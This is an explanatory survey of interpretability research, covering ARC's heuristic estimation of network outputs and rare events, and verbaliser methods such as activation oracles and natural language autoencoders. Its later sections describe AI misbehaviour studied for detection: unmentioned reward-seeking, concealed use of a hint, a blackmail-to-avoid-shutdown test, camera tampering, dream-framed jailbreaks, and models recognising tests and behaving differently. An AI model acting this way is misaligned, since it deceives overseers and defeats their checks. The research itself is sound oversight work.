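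A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a quantity and any arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments can change. Its estimates can be wrong, unlike the conclusion of a valid proof. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives several precedents from mathematics, including a 1971 argument by Erdős and Ulam that Fermat's Last Theorem was probably true, long before anyone proved it. Nobody has written down general rules for such arguments. Christiano and colleagues present this as their main open problem, because the rules would have to allow sensible arguments without allowing spurious ones. They describe one simple attempt and explain why it's inadequate.

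### One layer by hand

For a single neuron, the calculation is short. Suppose that, across all inputs, the neuron's total before the ReLU follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. Its average activation is then

E[ReLU] = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below x, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. For m = 0 and s = 1, the first term is zero and the second is φ(0), so the answer is 0.399. Estimating this by sampling, with a typical error of 1%, would take about 21,000 samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton.

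The next layer is harder because its inputs may be correlated. Take two neurons like the one above, each with an average activation of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A third neuron subtracts the second activation from the first and applies a ReLU to the result. If the two activations are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so s is 0.826. Treating the difference as Gaussian gives 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329 for the third neuron's average activation. The true average depends on how the first two neurons are related:

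| The first two neurons' totals | True average | Presuming independence | Using the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0 | 0.329 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Always opposite | 0.399 | 0.329 | 0.399 |

If the totals are always equal, their difference is always zero, and so is the third neuron's activation. The covariance shows this because it reduces the variance of the difference to zero.

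In the middle row, the estimate is 17% too high even though the presumption of independence is correct. The error comes from the other assumption, that the difference is Gaussian. Both activations are zero a quarter of the time, so their difference is exactly zero far more often than it would be if it were Gaussian.

### Covariance propagation and its errors

Covariance propagation extends this calculation to a whole network. The program stores the average μ of every activation in a layer and a table Σ of the covariances between them. Multiplying by the next layer's weights W gives

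new averages = W μ

new covariances = W Σ Wᵀ

This step is exact. At the ReLU, the program assumes that the totals are jointly Gaussian and uses the formula above for their averages. The covariance of two weakly correlated neurons i and j becomes roughly

Φ(mᵢ/sᵢ) × Φ(mⱼ/sⱼ) × (their covariance before the ReLU)

which is a quarter of its earlier value if both means are zero. The program repeats these steps until it reaches the output, without running a single input through the network.

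The Gaussian assumption works best in wide layers with random weights, where each total has many small, nearly unrelated terms. To improve the estimate, Wu and colleagues also track higher cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages and the second are the covariances. The third and higher ones are zero for a Gaussian, so they describe how a distribution departs from one. In a network of fixed depth and large width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K. At K = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse. Each extra order usually multiplies the computation by about n.

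Errors also build up with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's slightly wrong estimates. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. The method should therefore do well on wide, shallow networks and badly on narrow, deep ones.

### Rare outputs of small language models

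The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its first experiments on rare outputs using transformer language models with one to four layers. The resulting 2024 paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, is about estimating how often a model would output one particular rare token on random inputs from a known distribution. ARC describes the set-up as single-token argmax sampling, meaning the model always outputs its highest-scoring token.

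Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely and samples them more often than they would normally occur. It then corrects for the oversampling:

p ≈ average of [ hit × P(x) / Q(x) ]

where "hit" is 1 if input x produces the token and 0 if not, P(x) is the normal probability of x, and Q(x) is its probability in the biased sample. If the biased sample makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, each hit on it counts as a thousandth.

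Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values, and calculates how often that distribution would produce a given token. Suppose the token's score falls short of the highest competing score by 9.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the shortfall is Gaussian, the model would output the token about once in a million inputs, even if it never did so in the sample. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit. With a standard deviation of 2.2, it would be about eight in a million.

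Importance sampling performed better than activation extrapolation, and both performed better than ordinary sampling. This was a setback for ARC, because activation extrapolation was closer to its own ideas. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, or at least come close. If a model misbehaved only when its input contained a long password, the search would probably find nothing and the estimate would be far too low. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton in October 2025, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

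### Proofs as the strict alternative

Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with how close its bound came to the true accuracy.

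The longest proof runs the model on every possible input, which for four numbers between 0 and 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it would be infeasible for a language model. A shorter proof covers many inputs together by using facts about the mechanism, such as which number the model attends to. It must also assume the worst case for the unexplained parts of the network, which loosens the bound. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

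The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. Suppose a calculation leaves out 10,000 terms, each of size 0.01 and as likely to be positive as negative. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total error of 100, in case they all have the same sign. A heuristic estimator treats them as unrelated, which gives an expected total error of about 1. For a large network, the proof's bound could be too loose to use while the heuristic estimate is still useful, but the estimate is badly wrong if most of the terms have the same sign.

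### Why ARC expects an explanation to exist

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds to that risk by arguing that terms don't line up without a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians widely believe it, because an unexplained departure would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC similarly reasons that if a network behaves very differently from a heuristic estimate, some structure in the network must be responsible, and a reasonably short argument should be able to describe that structure and correct the estimate.

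In 2025, ARC turned this belief into a target called the matching sampling principle. Sampling with 1/ε² runs of a network gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC wants an estimator that does at least as well in the same time:

average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

The estimator may use an explanation about as long as the list of the network's weights. An explanation that long could just contain the answer to a single question, so the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

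The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't formally defined. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes the rule roughly as never assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. His example is the task of estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

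Suppose a program checks 1,000 of these 2³⁰ numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator counts the unchecked numbers as balancing out, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Moving that estimate further from zero would require an argument about prime factors. ARC wants estimators not to extrapolate from samples because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tests.

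ARC wants a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling, and hopes that such a method will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes roughly a million runs, but seeing all three together would take about 10¹⁸.

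### Results on random networks

ARC's results so far are for randomly generated problems. In 2025, it reported methods that compete with sampling for estimating the overlap of random half-spaces, the chance that a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. The most important result came in May 2026, when Wu and colleagues published their work on untrained networks made up only of MLP layers, with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

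Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling when the width n is large. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, but the main experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the results depended on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
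| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Fourth-order method worse than sampling |

They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. The saving in running time is smaller, because their current software spends most of its time on steps that hardly affect that count.

For rare events, they estimated how often a value in a network with four hidden layers would exceed 3. The calculation took about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000, and outperformed every alternative tested down to nearly 1 in 57 million. This is the clearest evidence that a calculation from weights can estimate the probability of events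 too rare to sample, although these networks were untrained.

Training causes problems for the current methods. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the method drops high-order cumulants and training could make those the largest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that estimation is difficult even for tiny trained networks.

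### A contest on deeper networks

ARC announced that challenge in 2026 to improve its methods for random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, as long as it stayed within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, ranked entries mainly by the accuracy of their estimates for the final layer. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

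Sampling did better among the methods that contestants published after the first phase. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's summary written with the help of a language model, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. The best published entries used carefully chosen inputs or refined forms of sampling, and some used a rough calculation to decide which neurons needed the most attention.

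The contestants also found that when they passed only averages and covariances forward, nearly all of the error was in the averages. Each layer's error carried through to the next at about full size, so the errors accumulated over 32 layers. At any one layer, about 97.5% of the error from the Gaussian assumption came from about 66 neurons whose input to the ReLU was often close to zero, where the function bends.

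One contestant found that multiplying by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third, matching the accuracy of the third-order method with a five-hundredth of the computation. Nobody has derived 0.992 from the network's structure, so the correction is useful for winning a contest but isn't yet the kind of explanation ARC is looking for.

The top leaderboard entries remained unpublished, so we can't tell from the census whether the best method used sampling. The second phase should have suited cumulant methods better, because L/n was eight times smaller than in the first phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

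### Watching a network learn

ARC plans to handle trained networks by starting with the random weights and adapting the estimate at each step of training. A program would detect structure as training adds it, record it in the explanation, and use it to keep the estimate accurate. The developer could then estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that probability.

Winer gives a cryptographic reason for watching training instead of examining the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does with each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network could recover its structure. Ordinary training may not produce anything so opaque, but ARC wants methods that would work even in the worst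 case. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use ARC's method.

People would also have to trust the explanation without reading it. ARC wants a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness of training, and doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Such a guarantee would be a reasonable basis for trust, but ARC doesn't have one for realistic networks yet. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

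### Detecting the right answer for the wrong reason

ARC has also hoped to use explanations to check individual outputs, an idea known as mechanistic anomaly detection. Its standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. During training, the cameras show the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, the AI might tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. The picture looks equally good in both cases, but a different mechanism produced it. A program with an explanation of the normal mechanism could raise an alarm whenever a good-looking result doesn't depend on that mechanism.

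It is hard to tell which differences matter. A harmless but unfamiliar request could also make the model work in an unusual way, and a detector that raised an alarm each time this happened would be little use. Hilton counts such false alarms among the objections that worry him most. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside to work on explaining why models perform well.

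### Objections from a former member

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training text. The full reason involves American history, which isn't in the weights, so an explanation has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if an explanation can include any regularity as a brute fact, it could also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and then it wouldn't help detect deception.

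Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from the outside world. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, because that is a matter of computation. Where possible, explanations should rely on simple facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

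The reply gives a clearer rule than ARC had before, but it also makes the task much larger. Real language models learn from human text, so ARC will have to separate facts about the data from the model's own computation. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem. Hilton at first hoped to leave it until later, but conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid it.

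Matolcsi's other main objection is that a program searching for the best explanation of a model could use up its compute before reaching the parts that matter for safety. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both, and the program could waste its time rediscovering Newton's theory. Christiano answers that the explanation would now cover only the structure that the model has learned. The estimator would handle the remaining details by computing for longer when a question depends on them. This avoids having to choose in advance what to explain, but it assumes that an explanation about as large as the model can capture all of its learned structure, which nobody has shown for a nontrivial trained network.

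In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back to lead the organisation, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search similar to training could find it. He gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

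## Turning an activation into text

A feature's label covers everything that activates the feature across many texts, so it doesn't describe what the model represented at one word of one conversation, where dozens of features may be active together. A verbaliser is a language model that takes a single activation, usually the whole residual stream at one position, and writes free text about it. The same word later in the conversation has a different activation, so it gets a different description.

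This has become more urgent as models get better at solving problems without writing out their steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Asking a model about its own activations

The simplest verbaliser is the target model itself, with no extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) patches an activation from one prompt into another prompt designed to bring out its content. The second prompt might be "Tell me facts about X", with the activation placed at X. The model then continues the text as usual.

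In one experiment, a language model turned activations from the last token of "Alexander the Great" into text at successive layers. Given activations from early layers, the model wrote about Great Britain. With later ones it wrote about the Great Depression, and with still later ones about Alexander the Great. This suggests that the model takes several layers to combine the words into one name.

The layers after the patch can add information. Given an activation that represents Alexander, the model might write that he was king of Macedon even if the activation did not contain that fact. Moving the activation to a separate prompt does at least keep other information in the original prompt from reaching the answer.

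Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, tried to measure how much the model adds. They had Llama 2 summarise a "message" that consisted of five copies of the activation, then scored each token of the summary:

relevance = P(token, with the activation) − P(token, without it)

Both probabilities take the earlier tokens of the summary as given. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Everest" should score highly, because the model would be unlikely to write it without the activation. "Attraction" should score low, because it follows easily from the words before it. A high score means the activation led to the word, but the word can still be wrong.

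On descriptions of scenes from text-based games, the summaries recovered 60–80% of the information about the state of objects. This was about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen property from an activation.

### Training on questions with known answers

Neither method trained the model to read activations from its middle layers, which differ from what its early layers normally receive. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. According to Barez and colleagues, training the verbaliser for the task in this way addresses the mismatch.

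The difficulty in training the verbaliser is knowing the right answers. LatentQA gets them by giving the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and collecting activations from the conversation. The verbaliser then has to answer questions about the assistant's tone from those activations. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, so nobody has to interpret an activation to create the training data.

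*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended this to more varied training data. An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers any question about one or more activations. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and the question. At each placeholder, the program adds the target model's activation to the oracle's own, much as SAEVerbalizer adds a feature's direction. Before adding it, the program rescales the target model's activation to the length of the oracle's, so that activations from different layers have a suitable size.

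The training data combined LatentQA's questions with seven yes-or-no classification tasks and the label-free task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training Qwen3-8B on about a million examples took only 10 GPU hours.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one task, each of 20 versions of Gemma gave hints about a word such as "moon" without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word never appeared in the text Gemma processed, and the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the oracle extracted information from the activations that a person couldn't have found in the transcript.

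The oracles were less successful when the secrets were facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these facts correctly. Given activations from a prompt containing only the person's name, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Untrained open models were right about 5% of the time.

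An oracle also gives an answer when it has little evidence, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers.

Text inversion also explains many of the oracles' apparent successes. An oracle trained to predict nearby tokens can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, so the researcher learns nothing that isn't already in the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations, text that the target model wrote, and activations from several layers and positions.

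### Passing the activation through a few concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make answers traceable by restricting what the verbaliser receives. An encoder first compresses the activation a:

a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ and b score the activation against 32,768 learned concepts, and TopK keeps the 16 highest scores at each token. W₂ converts these into a new list of numbers, which goes to a language model called the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the selected concepts can't depend on it. Because the original activation isn't passed to the decoder, its only information about the activation comes from the 16 concepts. Choi and colleagues' earlier software produced a written description of each concept.

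The two parts train on ordinary web text, with each passage divided into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two pieces, and the decoder learns to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. The decoder then trains on questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to claim that it had used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint, although the best results came from a version without the 16-concept limit.

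The 16-concept limit also hurt the decoder's performance in a test on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action half the time, while all the other methods did so less than 30% of the time. But for another kind of disguise, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, which shows that 16 concepts can't hold all the relevant information.

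The researchers also used the concepts to check the decoder's surprising answers. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time when asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. On 48 of 50 harmful prompts, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts.

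However, the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. Such a concept could be active on many harmless prompts, so it's weak support for the claim about liability. Decimal comparisons, such as 9.11 and 9.9, provide stronger evidence. On these, the decoder sometimes reported that Llama was considering dates, and concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. In earlier experiments, suppressing neurons related to dates corrected mistakes on these comparisons.

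### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from the activation itself, whereas the trained verbalisers above learn from known answers or nearby text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, an NLA uses ordinary English instead of a learned list of features.

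The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, R, turns z back into an estimate of h. Training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

after rescaling all activations to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.8, and the NLA gives 0.24. The FVE is then 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

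Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token's starting list of numbers, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned conversion turns its own activation at the last token into the estimate.

The verbaliser produces nonsense if it starts as a plain copy, so the researchers gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce this analysis from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

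The prompt asked Claude what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words, although the paper describes these analyses as summaries. Claude saw only the text, so the analyses are guesses about what the activation contains. They used short paragraphs with topic headings, a style the verbaliser kept throughout its later training.

Reinforcement learning then improved on the guesses. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and a description gets a higher reward if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it more accurately. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.24, the average is 0.25, so training makes the verbaliser more likely to write text like the third and less likely to write text like the first. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor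 trains on the same descriptions.

FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

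Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Outside researchers can train NLAs for smaller models, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rebuilt the method on Qwen3-8B with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. An existing NLA may also work on a new version of its target model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found little loss of FVE when applying one to lightly fine-tuned versions of its target.

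### Why a good reconstruction can come from bad text

The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation, so the text does not have to be readable or true. Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French, then reconstructing the activations from the altered text. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. It fell much further when they cut the descriptions to two or three sentences, but this shortening also removes real content. Writing quality still declined steadily during training.

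The verbaliser could also get reward by repeating the input, since the same words would put the reconstructor in a similar state. It can't reproduce a long context in 500 tokens, but it sometimes quotes sentences from the context.

Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, considers this the main problem. As *Cycle consistent activation oracles* puts it, training rewards the verbaliser for "something that makes the model land in a similar state". In one example, the input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the verbaliser described Sarah giving away marbles. Getting the outline right, as it did here, may be enough for a good reconstruction. In a test with 1,000 activations, 95.7% of the reconstructions were closer to the right activation than to any other.

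A description can therefore identify an activation without reporting its content accurately. Chalnev also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same Qwen3-8B activations:

| Question about the text | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
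| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language score rose to 78.5% when Chalnev added text in other languages to the training data. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer in 50 attempts, although a probe could read the first digit every time. A probe usually works better when the question is known in advance.

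A verbaliser might also add information that the target model hasn't yet computed. For example, if it can reconstruct a sum from an activation, it might solve the sum itself and include the answer. The choice of warm start matters too, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports nearly the same reconstruction accuracy from an NLA that started with implausible statements.

### Checking descriptions by other means

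For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then checked in other ways, such as by editing the description. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually followed it with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already included that word.

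The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, R, and shifted the model's activation at the line break in the direction R(edited) − R(original). When the shift was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and in one case wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were incoherent. The result is reasonable evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, but the edited text contained "mouse" and "house", so the shift might simply have made the model more likely to write those words.

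In a second experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and used the resulting difference to change one activation in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no numbers, so this result is harder to explain as a push towards particular words. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

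The most useful result came from an unplanned fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions contained references to Russian long before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the switch. Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, references to that language appeared early, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

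The verbaliser's text led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. The text hadn't described the faulty data, but it gave them a specific idea they could test outside the model. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In a third case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. SAE features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

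The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but the graph doesn't test it. The graph supports only the part of the descriptions about where 491 came from.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

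Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but it might also represent that suspicion internally without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

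To measure this more widely, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They used a language model to check the descriptions for direct references to a test or benchmark. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference. The language model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 hand-labelled descriptions.

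By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the figures:

| Transcripts | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

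The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that the measure can flag a transcript for discussing testing even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to change the model's measured awareness of being tested. They found a direction in the activations that separates a prompt with a test announcement from a similar prompt without one. Adding this direction increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations in that experiment, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

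These results are consistent with NLAs detecting awareness that the model doesn't express. They aren't decisive, because realistic prompts also contain fewer words typical of tests, and the verbaliser might recognise a benchmark from its format. The effect of subtracting the direction is harder to explain this way, since the prompt stays the same.

The researchers warn that the measure is relative: it can help compare evaluations, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The score also depends on the number of descriptions. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 of them would wrongly flag a transcript about 4.9% of the time, and 500 would do so about 39% of the time. Sampling can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens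 covered only a small part of each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't reflect it.

It would be simpler to ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, but the model could lie, or it could infer an answer from the full transcript that it hadn't considered earlier. Asking an activation oracle has a different drawback, because the question itself suggests an answer. When the researchers turned their verbaliser into an oracle, rewording a question shifted its scores by as much as 10%. Text produced without a leading question is better evidence, if it's accurate.

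### Which claims tend to be false

The descriptions contain many confabulations. One description from the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the input. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. They found that accuracy depended on how specific the claim was:

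| Type of claim | Example | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | Most often supported |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | Less often supported |

Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the verbaliser's output for a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a real collection of such records that did not appear in the passage. This is the same pattern as in Chalnev's example of apples and marbles.

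Claims that recurred across descriptions of nearby activations were also more likely to be true. The researchers found this by describing the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many descriptions contained each claim about the final token. But neighbouring activations can be similar, so the verbaliser could also repeat a mistake.

The reconstructor was only slightly useful for telling true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. These trends were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with further training, although training might be expected to reduce it if true claims help reconstruction more.

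Anthropic therefore advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Reading many descriptions soon becomes impractical. 500-token descriptions of every position in a 10,000-token transcript would total 5 million tokens.

All these findings concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. That check isn't possible for a claim such as "the model suspects a test", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether the verbaliser is more or less accurate on such claims than on claims about Korean history.

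## Whether the generated text is true

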